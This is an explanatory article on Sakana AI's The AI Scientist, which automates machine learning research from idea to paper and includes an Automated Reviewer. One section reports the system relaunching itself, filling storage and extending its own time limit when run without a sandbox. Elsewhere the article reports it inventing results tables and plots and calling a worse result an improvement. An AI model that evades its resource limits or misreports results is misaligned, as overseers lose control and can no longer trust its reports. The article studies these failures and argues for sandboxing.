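# How Sakana AI's The AI Scientist automates the research pipeline

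## What The AI Scientist does and where it came from

The AI Scientist is a software system that carries a machine learning study from the first idea to a finished paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC), the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in Nature on 25 March 2026, describes the system in full. Seven months later, *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) presented a successor.

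The AI Scientist is a program that contains no new AI model. It sends requests to existing language models, runs the code they return and sends back the results. It works in four phases. First, it proposes research ideas and checks them against the published literature. It then writes and runs the code for the experiments. Next, it uses the results to draft a complete paper with figures and references. Finally, a separate component, the Automated Reviewer, scores the paper using a conference's guidelines and recommends acceptance or rejection.

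### Why machine learning

Lu and colleagues chose machine learning because its experiments typically take place entirely on a computer. Automating a chemistry laboratory requires machines to handle the chemicals, whereas a machine learning study needs a dataset, a program and a processor. Many of the datasets are free to download, and the second version of the system, described by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), fetches them from Hugging Face, a public site for datasets and models. Software that can write and run a program can therefore perform the whole experiment. Relying on software also limits the system to computational experiments, though its builders expect to reach other sciences through automated laboratories or through people who run the experiments for it.

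The AI Scientist studies the kind of technology it runs on, so its discoveries could in principle improve it. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, Shengran Hu, a doctoral student and co-author, calls this one of the most exciting directions the work points toward. The Nature paper reports no experiment in which the system improves itself.

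### A machine learning experiment in miniature

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In symbols, it computes

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta),$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce text, a computer draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Program code is text too, so the same procedure writes programs.

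An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The surrounding software gives the model a goal, carries out each action the model writes, such as running a script or searching a database, and returns the result before prompting the model for the next action. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the first version, mentions some common additions to the loop, such as asking the model to reason in steps before it answers, or to criticise and revise its own draft.

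In another example from the preprint, the experiment is a program that trains a small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, on the works of Shakespeare. The run takes a few minutes. The AI Scientist's work on this example involves two language models. A large commercial model writes the code, and the code trains the small one.

If the tiny network reads one character at a time, training shows it passages of Shakespeare and adjusts $\theta$ so that the character that really comes next becomes more probable. The usual measure of success is the loss,

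$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta),$$

which researchers compute on $T$ characters of text that they held back from training. Lower is better, and a network that gave every true character a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Some numbers, called hyperparameters, are not part of $\theta$. The programmer chooses them before the run, including the number of layers in the network and the size of each adjustment (the learning rate). Tuning them means trying several values and keeping the best.

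Suppose a researcher suspects that smaller adjustments toward the end of training would help. The unchanged program, called the baseline, reaches a loss of 1.50, and the modified program reaches 1.48 (the figures are invented). The difference may be due to chance, because the network starts from random parameters and reads the passages in random order. A single number, the random seed, determines both. If five baseline runs with different seeds give losses between 1.47 and 1.53, a difference of 0.02 is well within the noise. Careful studies therefore repeat each run with several seeds and report the mean and the spread. They also tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. If a researcher tries twenty learning rates for one and a single rate for the other, any difference may come only from the tuning.

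Suppose next that the researcher makes two changes at once, shrinking the late adjustments and switching off random parts of the network during training, and the loss falls to 1.40. In an ablation, the researcher removes one of the changes and repeats the run. If the loss stays at 1.40 without switching parts off, doing so contributed nothing, and a paper that credits it with the improvement is wrong.

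### How the field judges papers

In computer science, the most prestigious place to publish is usually a conference rather than a journal, unlike in other fields. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer follows the guidelines of one such conference, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). The 2025 human test took place at a workshop of another, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

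Each submission goes to several reviewers and to an area chair, an experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers. Under ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), the chair looks for three good reviews per paper. For the 2025 conference ICLR (2024) gave reviewers four questions to answer:

- What specific problem does the paper tackle?
- Is the approach well motivated and well placed in the literature?
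- Do the results support the claims?
- Does the work contribute new and significant knowledge?

A paper can be accepted without beating the best existing method. The authors reply to the reviews and a discussion follows. The area chair then weighs the reviews in a meta-review and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. More senior chairs help make the final decision.

Reviewers also give numbers. The form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022) has marks from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, a mark from 1 to 5 for the reviewer's own confidence, and an overall score from 1 to 10:

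| Score | Label | Meaning, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Award quality | Flawless, with groundbreaking impact on one or more areas of AI |
| 9 | Very strong accept | Flawless, groundbreaking in at least one area and excellent in several |
| 8 | Strong accept | Technically strong, novel, excellent impact on at least one area |
| 7 | Accept | Solid, with high impact on at least one sub-area |
| 6 | Weak accept | Solid, moderate-to-high impact, no major concerns |
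| 5 | Borderline accept | Solid, and the reasons to accept outweigh the reasons to reject |
| 4 | Borderline reject | Solid, but the reasons to reject outweigh the reasons to accept |
| 3 | Reject | For instance, technical flaws or weak evaluation |
| 2 | Strong reject | For instance, major technical flaws or poor evaluation |
| 1 | Very strong reject | For instance, trivial results |

The line between rejection and acceptance is therefore between 4 and 5, although a 5 is a hesitant acceptance. The scores alone do not decide the outcome. The NeurIPS organisers tell chairs in the *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2022) not to focus too much on scores and to look carefully at the comments.

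Reviewing at NeurIPS is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. Reviewers mostly read. ICLR tells its reviewers that they need not open the supplementary material, and NeurIPS warns anyone who runs submitted code to isolate it first, because nobody has vetted it. A favourable review is therefore decent evidence that a manuscript is clear and its argument plausible, but much weaker evidence that the code did what the manuscript describes, which matters a lot when a machine has written both.

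Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, each with one theme and its own paper selection. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* presents them as an informal venue for work in progress. Their acceptance standards are lower than the main conference's. The Nature paper reports that the ICLR 2025 main conference accepted 32% of submissions, while the workshop that received the system's papers accepted 70%.

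### What earlier systems automated

Programs that do some part of science are about as old as AI research. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in 1964, helped chemists identify unknown organic molecules from their mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Chemists supplied the knowledge and the questions. AM, a program that Douglas Lenat presented in 1976, chose its own topics in mathematics. It used many heuristics, or rules of thumb, to steer it toward promising concepts and rate what it found for usefulness and "interestingness". AM eventually stopped making interesting discoveries. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, explained that it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, so people had to keep supplying them. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, described a program meant to fix this by learning new heuristics as well as new concepts.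 Haase, in *Discovery Systems*, wrote in 1987 that AM's promise had not come true and no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

Later successes came from narrowing the task, while people still chose the question and wrote the paper. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. People picked that problem and decide what to do with the predictions. In their preprint, Lu and colleagues see the same pattern in materials science, where programs made large advances within well-understood domains whose parameters people had fixed in advance. They also see it in machine learning, where automated searches for better hyperparameters or network designs stayed within a space that researchers had defined by hand.

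Language models eased the first of these limits, because a model that writes code can propose changes that nobody listed beforehand. Shortly before The AI Scientist, Sakana AI tried this in LLM-Squared, a 2024 project with Oxford and Cambridge. A language model wrote new algorithms for training language models, and one of them, DiscoPOP, matched or beat the methods then in use. Sakana AI says the project gave it the idea that models could now do AI research. LLM-Squared still had a fixed goal, whereas The AI Scientist also lets the model choose the question, within a research area that a person names.

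### Versions, authors and interests

Sakana AI was a year old at the time. David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded it in 2023, and it first announced in October 2026 that it would train its own language models from scratch (Sakana AI, 2026). The AI Scientist has run on models from other companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date | Publication | System | Who writes the starting code | Institutions |
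|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Lu and colleagues, preprint | Template-based version | A person | Sakana AI, Oxford, UBC, Vector Institute |
| April 2025 | Yamada and colleagues, preprint | Template-free version, also called AI Scientist-v2 | The system | The same four |
| 25 March 2026 | Lu and colleagues, Nature | Both versions, under the name The AI Scientist | A person or the system | The same four |
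| October 2026 | Lange and colleagues, preprint | The Agentic Scientist (code repository AI-Scientist-v3) | A person, or an agent working from a person's brief | Sakana AI |

The template-based version starts from a template, a small working experiment such as the Shakespeare run, and modifies it. Yamada and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this version. A human programmer had to write a new template for every new topic, and the system ran its experiments one after another, each building on the last, which made its research short-sighted. The template-free version writes its own first program and explores several branches of experiments at once. It produced the manuscript that passed peer review at the ICLR workshop in 2025. The Nature paper, which the journal received in July 2025 and accepted in February 2026, covers both versions and adds new measurements. The Agentic Scientist is a separate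 system that can work alone or with a human researcher.

The Nature paper and the 2025 preprint have the same eight authors. Six of them also signed the first preprint: Jeff Clune, Jakob Foerster, David Ha, Robert Tjarko Lange, Chris Lu and Cong Lu. Shengran Hu and Yutaro Yamada joined for the second version. Lange, Yamada and Ha are among the successor's five authors, all of them at Sakana AI.

In the Nature paper's statement of competing interests, six of the eight authors (the two Lus, Lange, Yamada, Hu and Ha) declare that they are Sakana AI employees or consultants. Clune, the principal investigator, is affiliated with the Vector Institute and Google DeepMind. According to the statement, Sakana AI does not pay Clune, the project has no connection to Google DeepMind, and UBC reviewed and approved these arrangements. Foerster declares no competing interests. Funding came from Schmidt Futures,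 the Canadian research council NSERC, the Vector Institute, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme and a private donor. Such ties are ordinary in the field, but they matter when judging the results because the same team built the system, designed the Automated Reviewer that graded its output, and picked the three papers that went to human reviewers.

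## The first version, August 2024: extending code written by a human

In the template-based version, a person supplies a small working experiment, and The AI Scientist proposes changes to it, tries them and writes a paper about the results. Lu and colleagues released this version in August 2024 and examined in detail one of its papers, about a method called adaptive dual-scale denoising. That paper illustrates the pipeline well because most of its strengths and errors can be traced to specific steps.

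### What a person supplies

A template is a folder of files. `experiment.py` trains a model and saves measurements, and `plot.py` graphs them. The folder also holds the skeleton of a paper in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The person adds one or two example ideas and the baseline results.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on three templates:

- Language modelling: the Shakespeare experiment, extended to two other text collections.
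- Grokking: a small transformer learns arithmetic tasks. The template is for studying a poorly understood effect in which a network that mastered its training examples long ago suddenly starts to get new examples right.
- Diffusion: a small network learns to generate points on a plane.

The denoising paper came from the diffusion template. A diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, learns to produce data by learning to remove noise. In training, the program takes a real data point $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

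$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so later steps are noisier. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, and training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. To generate new samples, the program starts from random points and removes the predicted noise one step at a time.

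In an image generator, each data point is a picture. Here it is a dot with two coordinates, and 100,000 dots together form a circle, a line, two crescent moons or a dinosaur. The trained model should produce new dots that fall on the same shape. The program measures how well it does with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx,$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the real dots and $q$ that of the generated ones. It is zero when the two match, and lower is better. The program cannot compute the integral exactly, so it estimates the value from the distances between neighbouring dots. The baseline takes about 37 seconds to train on one shape, which leaves time to try many variations.

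### Proposing ideas

The system prompts a language model for one idea at a time. Lu and colleagues tell the model it is an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper" and give it a description of the area, the full text of `experiment.py` and all the ideas it has already generated. They ask for an idea that is feasible with this code, needs no other datasets and matters beyond the dataset or model being studied.

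The model first writes out its reasoning and then fills in a structured record, which the software can read automatically. The record for the denoising paper, the sixth idea of its run, came out like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", with a subtitle about balancing features when the data have few dimensions |
| Experiment plan | Split the network into a global and a local branch, learn how to weight them at each step, train on all four shapes, compare KL divergence and samples with the baseline |
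| Interestingness | 9 out of 10 |
| Feasibility | 8 out of 10 |
| Novelty | 8 out of 10 |
| Novel after literature search | Yes |

The model has three rounds to criticise and revise the idea. The system then adds the record to the idea archive, which it includes in the model's prompt for the next idea. Lu and colleagues borrowed this design from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a collection of solutions and mutates them to produce new ones, and they use the language model to do the mutating.

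In one grokking run, the human-written sample idea was to change the batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model, then proposed varying the size of the network, comparing training algorithms, skewing the training data toward low numbers and adding noise to the inputs. These are sensible variations on a known experiment, and none involves a new kind of question. Lu and colleagues also found that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas.

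The model's scores for its own ideas carry little information. In that grokking run, it gave its first six ideas an 8 or 9 for interestingness, a 7 or 8 for feasibility and 7 to 9 for novelty, although the prompt includes a request for cautious and realistic ratings. The human example has a 6 and two 4s. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to overrate its ideas.

In the full design, the archive also holds the review scores of finished papers, so that the system can learn which ideas worked. Lu and colleagues left this out of their experiments. They generated all the ideas for a run in advance so that they could work on many papers in parallel, and they saw no resulting drop in review scores. Because each run went through a single batch of ideas, their results do not test the more ambitious claim that the system can build on its own discoveries.

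### Checking ideas against the literature

The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a public search engine for research papers, to check whether each idea is new. Lu and colleagues prompt the language model to be "a harsh critic for novelty". The model has up to ten rounds to decide, and in each round it writes a query and receives the top ten results with their abstracts. If it finds a paper that overlaps significantly with the idea, the system discards the idea.

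The rule favours acceptance because an idea counts as novel if the model has searched and found no significant overlap, so an idea that isn't new can pass after a bad search. Good searches are also hard to write. Lu and colleagues advise the model that a query works best if it can recall the exact name of the paper or its authors, so the model is least likely to find papers it does not already know.

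Most ideas passed the novelty check. Claude Sonnet 3.5 rated 146 of its 154 ideas as novel, counting the human examples, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, rated 108 of its 154 as novel. These figures do not show which model is more original, because each model rated its own ideas. Outside researchers later questioned the check, and Lu and colleagues concede in the supplement to the Nature paper that the system can write a paper without detecting that someone has already explored the idea. For the denoising paper, they could draw on their own experience of publishing on diffusion models, and as far as they knew, the idea had not been widely studied.

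### Running the experiments

Aider, an open-source coding assistant by Paul Gauthier, makes all the changes to the code. It sends the relevant files and a request to a language model and applies the edits the model returns. With the best models of the time, it solved 18.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects. Lu and colleagues considered this remarkable in 2024, and they say that this level of reliability, together with their own additions, made the full pipeline possible.

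The work goes in a loop:

1. Aider reads the idea and the baseline results and plans up to five experiments.
2. It edits `experiment.py` for the next experiment on the list.
3. The surrounding software runs the edited file with a fixed command and stops it after 7,200 seconds, or two hours.
4. If the program crashes or runs out of time, Aider receives the error message and tries to repair the code, up to four times.
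5. If the program finishes, Aider receives the results, writes notes on them in the experimental journal and revises its plan for the next experiment.

The journal in this version is a plain text file. When the experiments are over, Aider rewrites `plot.py` to draw the paper's figures and adds a description of each one to the journal. The script can run for at most ten minutes. Lu and colleagues ask for detailed descriptions because another call to a language model will use them to write the report. The system cannot view images, so it describes the figures without having seen them.

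For the denoising paper, Aider replaced the single network with two networks of the same design and added their outputs:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) = w_1(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{global}}(x_t,t) + w_2(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{local}}(Wx_t+b,\;t)$$

The global branch receives the noisy dot unchanged and is meant to learn the overall outline of the shape. The local branch is meant to learn the fine detail, so it receives an "upscaled" version of the dot, in which a learned matrix $W$ and offset $b$ turn two coordinates into four. A small network takes the step $t$ as input and sets the branch weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which always add up to one. The model can thus give more weight to one branch early in the denoising and to the other later.

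Aider developed this design in stages. It first fixed both weights at one half, then let the program learn them, then studied how they changed over the denoising steps, and finally added a layer to the weighting network. It also made the network output the weights so that it could plot them, although the template had no code for that kind of graph. Lu and colleagues were particularly impressed that the system adjusted its code in response to weak early results.

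### Writing the paper

Aider fills in the LaTeX skeleton one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion, and sees everything it has already written. Aider also revises each section once as it goes. Lu and colleagues provide tips for each section, based on a popular guide to writing machine learning papers. They instruct the model to use only real citations and only real results, taken from the notes and figures.

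At this stage the text has no citations, and the related work section is only an outline. The system now searches Semantic Scholar again, for up to 20 rounds. For each paper it selects, it writes a short note on where and how to cite it, and Aider works the citation into the text. The software adds the bibliography entry, so the model does not have to write it from memory. Because the experiments are already over, the system can discuss any closely related method it finds but can no longer test against it.

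A final pass removes repetition because the drafts tend to be wordy. The software then compiles the LaTeX into a PDF and sends any errors back to Aider for up to five rounds of correction. The finished paper goes to the Automated Reviewer for a score.

### What the denoising paper got right and wrong

The result was an 11-page manuscript with the final title *DualScale Diffusion*. Lu and colleagues found that its main numbers matched the experiment logs exactly. The mathematical description was precise, and the paper listed the need for more computation as a drawback. Training took about twice as long as for the baseline, averaging 75 seconds instead of 37.

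The paper contains the KL divergence for each experiment (lower is better):

| Shape | Baseline | Two branches, equal weights | Learned weights | Weight analysis | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.354 | 0.369 | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.345 |
| Dinosaur | 0.989 | 0.820 | 0.871 | 1.034 | 0.862 |
| Line | 0.161 | 0.172 | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| Moons | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.093 |

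The main result is on the dinosaur dataset, where the divergence fell by 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. On the moons dataset it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which is 3.3% worse, but The AI Scientist reported this as a "3.3% improvement". Every version of the new method did worse than the baseline on the moons, yet The AI Scientist claimed consistent improvements on all datasets in the introduction.

The table also weakens the explanation for the headline result. On the dinosaur, the simplest two-branch version, with equal weights, reached 0.820, a 17% reduction that beats the final version. The adaptive weighting that gives the paper its name therefore did not produce the gain on this shape. On the other three shapes, equal weights did worse than the baseline and learned weights did better than equal ones, which is some evidence for adaptive weighting.

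Chance may account for much of the rest. The paper describes the weight analysis only as a study of how the weights behave. If it used the same network as the experiment before it, the same method scored 0.871 in one run and 1.034 in the other, a gap larger than the improvement over the baseline. Several runs with different random seeds would have shown whether chance was responsible, but the paper gives only one number per experiment. The AI Scientist wrote that it had used a fixed random seed, but the diffusion template that Lu and colleagues print in the Nature supplement doesn't set one.

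The AI Scientist wrote that it had used an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, but the experiments ran on the newer H100. It had no information about which processor it was running on, so it guessed, and it also guessed the version of its machine learning library. Among the more cosmetic flaws, the text refers to experiments by their labels in the log, such as "Run 2", and the bibliography has only nine entries.

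The most serious error is in the code. The upscaling layer computes four numbers from the two coordinates, but the next line uses only the first two and ignores the rest. The local branch therefore receives two numbers, just like the global branch, and they are simply a linear remix of the original coordinates. Nothing about this input favours fine detail. The equations in the paper describe a four-number input, so a reader who saw only the paper could not have found the mistake. (The Nature supplement repeats the criticism but prints different code, in which the upscaling layer has 256 outputs and the local branch uses all of them.)

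Lu and colleagues suspect that the method instead helps because its two networks and learned weighting resemble a mixture of experts, a common design in which several networks share the work and a small one decides how much each contributes. The learned weights did shift over the denoising steps, so the branches may have specialised after all, but nobody tested this. They rate the work at about the level of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but doesn't fully understand why it succeeds. The Automated Reviewer gave the paper a 5 and recommended rejection.

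### How many ideas became papers

Lu and colleagues ran each template with four language models, all from 2024: Claude Sonnet 3.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B. A run covered about fifty ideas and took about 12 hours on eight H100 processors, at a cost of roughly $10 to $15 per paper. Lu and colleagues give these results in the Nature supplement, with the number of papers that compiled and the Automated Reviewer's mean score on the NeurIPS scale of 1 to 10:

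| Model (2024) | Diffusion: papers from 51 ideas | Mean score | Language: papers from 52 ideas | Mean score | Grokking: papers from 51 ideas | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37 | 2.97 | 19 | 2.89 | 25 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 2.81 | 15 | 2.60 | 12 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 28 | 2.61 | 19 | 2.63 | 32 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20 | 1.30 | 19 | 1.16 | 27 | 1.11 |

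Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned 81 of 154 ideas into papers, and the average paper scored about 3, which means "reject". All four models are now long out of date, so the table is a poor guide to what the pipeline would achieve today.

Llama produced 66 papers that compiled, more than GPT-4o's 43, but many of them lacked whole sections or results, and their scores were close to the bottom of the scale.

In the 2024 preprint, the bottleneck for Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the experiment code. Of its 146 ideas that passed the novelty check, 83 got through their experiments, and all 83 became papers. GPT-4o got 69 ideas through the experiments but finished only 45 papers, because it often wrote LaTeX that did not compile. DeepSeek Coder was by far the cheapest model, but it often failed to give its edits in the format that Aider needs.

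The preprint reported higher scores than the Nature paper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 3.82 on diffusion, 4.05 on language modelling and 3.44 on grokking, and its best diffusion paper received a 6. On this basis, Sakana AI announced in 2024 that the system could produce papers its reviewer judged a "Weak Accept" at a top conference. In the Nature results, no paper from these runs scores above 5. The Automated Reviewer was using a different language model by then, which probably explains most of the drop. The number of compiled papers also differs between the two publications, by at most four in any run.

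Lu and colleagues read the papers and found problems that a score does not reveal. In language modelling, the network should predict each character only from the earlier ones, but for some ideas the modified code leaked information about later characters, which made the results look impressive. *StyleFusion*, one of the papers they highlight, adds a component to the transformer that is supposed to adapt to writing style. They suspect that the component works because it makes the network larger, and the style labels it trains on appear to be random.

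The system also had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger. When it changed the measure of success, it sometimes still compared the new values with the old baseline. It occasionally made up results. An early writing prompt required the model to always include confidence intervals and ablations, and when no such experiments existed, the model sometimes invented an entire table of results. Lu and colleagues fixed this by telling the model to include only results it had directly observed.

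The system's developers advise readers to treat its papers as hints of ideas worth following up, and not to take their content at face value. For example, one paper proposed that the sudden improvement in grokking happens as the network finds a more compressed description of its data, but the execution was poor. The paper, which scored a 3, measured complexity by counting the parameters above a threshold, included a fabricated plot, and had no related work section.

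Months later, a human team published *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, which explored effectively the same idea in more depth and executed it better. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount the episode in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. Jeff Clune, a co-author of both that collection and The AI Scientist, attributes the overlap to humans and machines drawing on the same body of knowledge. The system had produced hundreds of papers by then, so one match with later human work is weak evidence about its ideas in general, but it does show that a paper with a score of 3 can contain an idea that researchers find worth pursuing.

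### What the code did without a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach or use up. Lu and colleagues ran the system with very little of this, although it was executing code that nobody had read. They report several incidents:

- In one run, the system added a command to the experiment file that launched the same file again. Each copy started another, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in.
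- In another, it changed the code to save a copy of the model after every training update. The copies took up nearly a terabyte of storage.
- When experiments ran past the time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In the example that Dharna and colleagues show, it changed two hours to four.
- It occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries, which is a security risk because such libraries can contain harmful code.

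Sakana AI presented the script that relaunched itself and the extended time limit as "bloopers", in which the system tried to increase its chance of success. In Dharna and colleagues, the developers call such attempts "sneaky" and say they were easy to spot and patch, but worry about what a more devious system might try. The collection treats the case as a warning that an automated researcher may find it easier to exploit its experimental setup than to do the research.

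Aider may have raised the time limit simply because it receives a timeout as an error to fix, and a higher limit makes the error go away. The experiment prompt published by Lu and colleagues contains no time limit or reason for one. The timer also seems to have been in the experiment file, which Aider was supposed to edit, rather than in the separate program that runs it. On this reading, the system did not break into anything, but it fixed the error in a way its developers did not want. That is a safety concern whether or not the system intended to evade control.

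The same freedom was occasionally useful. The developers had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, and The AI Scientist fixed the resulting error in every run that produced a paper.

Lu and colleagues recommend strict sandboxing. They suggest running the system in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and resource limits, with capped storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar. In the Nature supplement, they add a cap on processes and still describe the system's own sandboxing as minimal, so users have to add their own protections. The storage cap would have stopped the saved models from filling a terabyte, and the process cap would have stopped the relaunching script. Neither cap would prevent edits to a timer inside the experiment file, so the time limit has to be enforced from outside the container, where the generated code cannot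 change it.

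## The Automated Reviewer: how the system grades papers

The scores in the previous section, including the 5 for the denoising paper, came from the Automated Reviewer. Lu and colleagues needed it because The AI Scientist can write hundreds of papers in a week, more than a team can read closely. They later used it to compare language models and computing budgets, so those comparisons are reliable only if its scores are.

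### From a PDF to a verdict

The Automated Reviewer is a fixed series of requests to a language model. In the Nature version the model is OpenAI's o4-mini, and Lu and colleagues describe these steps:

1. A software library called PyMuPDF extracts the text from the paper's PDF. This step loses the figures.
2. The software combines the text with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines in a prompt, which tells the model that it is an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue.
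3. The model returns a structured record with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, the NeurIPS scores and a decision to accept or reject.
4. The software sends the same request four more times. The five reviews differ because the model draws its tokens at random.
5. In a sixth request, the model receives all five reviews and acts as the area chair. The prompt tells it to be "critical and cautious" and to find consensus. Its decision is final.

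Five reviews from one model are less independent than reviews from five people. Repetition reduces random variation, but a blind spot in the model will affect all five reviews. The Automated Reviewer also judges novelty from memory because it does not search the literature. It is not given the code or the experiment logs. Lu and colleagues left out the logs deliberately because human reviewers usually judge only the finished paper.

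The 2024 review of the denoising paper illustrates these limits. It contained reasonable objections to the extra computing cost and the narrow choice of datasets. It did not mention that the paper presented a worse result on the moons dataset as an improvement, although both numbers were in the text. Lu and colleagues note that the review only partly caught the problem with the upscaling layer, through a request for more detail about that step. The review also included criticism of an "autoencoder aggregator", which the method does not have. The phrase may have come from an example review of another paper, which was included in the prompt.

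That version ran on GPT-4o, which revised each review over five rounds, at $0.25 to $0.50 per review. GPT-4o was too strict when it made the decision itself. Given one example review, it rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Lu and colleagues therefore replaced its decision with a rule that accepted papers with an overall score of at least 6. The Nature version drops the example, the rounds of revision and this rule, but keeps the five reviews and the area chair.

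### How to count a reviewer's mistakes

To test the Automated Reviewer, Lu and colleagues ran it on papers that people had submitted to ICLR and compared its decisions with the conference's. The comparison treats the conference's decision as correct. There are two kinds of mistake:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of papers rejected by the conference that the reviewer accepts.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of papers accepted by the conference that the reviewer rejects.

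Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1-\mathrm{FPR})+(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{2} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}}{2}.$$

On ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, the Automated Reviewer had an FPR of 0.45 and an FNR of 0.17, which gives 1 − (0.45 + 0.17)/2 = 0.69. Coin flips would give 0.50, and so would rejecting every paper. (Lu and colleagues estimate balanced accuracy by randomly discarding papers from the larger group, so some of their figures differ from the formula by a few hundredths.)

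The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of the reviewer's acceptances that the conference also accepted, with recall $R = 1 - \mathrm{FNR}$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

It is high only if the reviewer finds most of the accepted papers without accepting many others.

### The human yardstick

Human reviewers disagree, so a useful test is whether the Automated Reviewer predicts a conference's decisions as well as a second group of people would. NeurIPS measured this disagreement in 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. If the conference repeated the process, about half of the accepted papers would be different.

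Lu and colleagues treat one committee's decisions as correct and grade the other's against them. They leave out withdrawn papers, which leaves 764:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 462 |

The second committee's false positive rate is 96/558, or 0.17, and its false negative rate is 107/206, or 0.52. Lu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.66. The "human" in their comparison is therefore a committee of several reviewers and an area chair.

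The next table compares this with the Automated Reviewer's results in the Nature paper. The last two rows show what a program could score without reading anything, and some of their values are calculated here from the published figures.

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
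| Plain accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Plain accuracy if it rejected everything | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| F1 score if it accepted everything | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The 2025 papers provide a separate test on decisions that o4-mini cannot have memorised, because they appeared after its training data ended. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 on the older papers to 0.66 on these, and Lu and colleagues say that memorisation may have helped a little with the older ones. The drop came from the Automated Reviewer accepting a larger share of the rejected papers, while the share of accepted papers it missed stayed the same.

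### Does it match human reviewers?

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people. The balanced accuracy results support this conclusion. Their test found no significant difference in either period, although with samples of this size it could have missed a real gap of about five percentage points.

The human committee and the Automated Reviewer have similar averages but make opposite errors. The human committee was strict and missed half of the papers that the other committee accepted. The Automated Reviewer is lenient and accepted about 58% of the older ICLR papers, while the conference accepted 35% of them. Its acceptance is therefore fairly weak evidence, raising the chance that the conference accepted a paper from 35% to about 50%. A rejection is more informative because it lowers that chance to about 14%. Most papers from the template-based version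 scored in the rejection range, and this asymmetry makes their low scores more believable than high scores would be.

The Automated Reviewer's plain accuracy is lower than the human committee's, at 0.63 to 0.65 against 0.73. But plain accuracy depends heavily on the share of papers the conference accepted. A program that rejected every paper would match the committee's 0.73 on the NeurIPS papers and the Automated Reviewer's 0.65 on the older ICLR papers. The Automated Reviewer clearly beats that program only on the 2025 papers.

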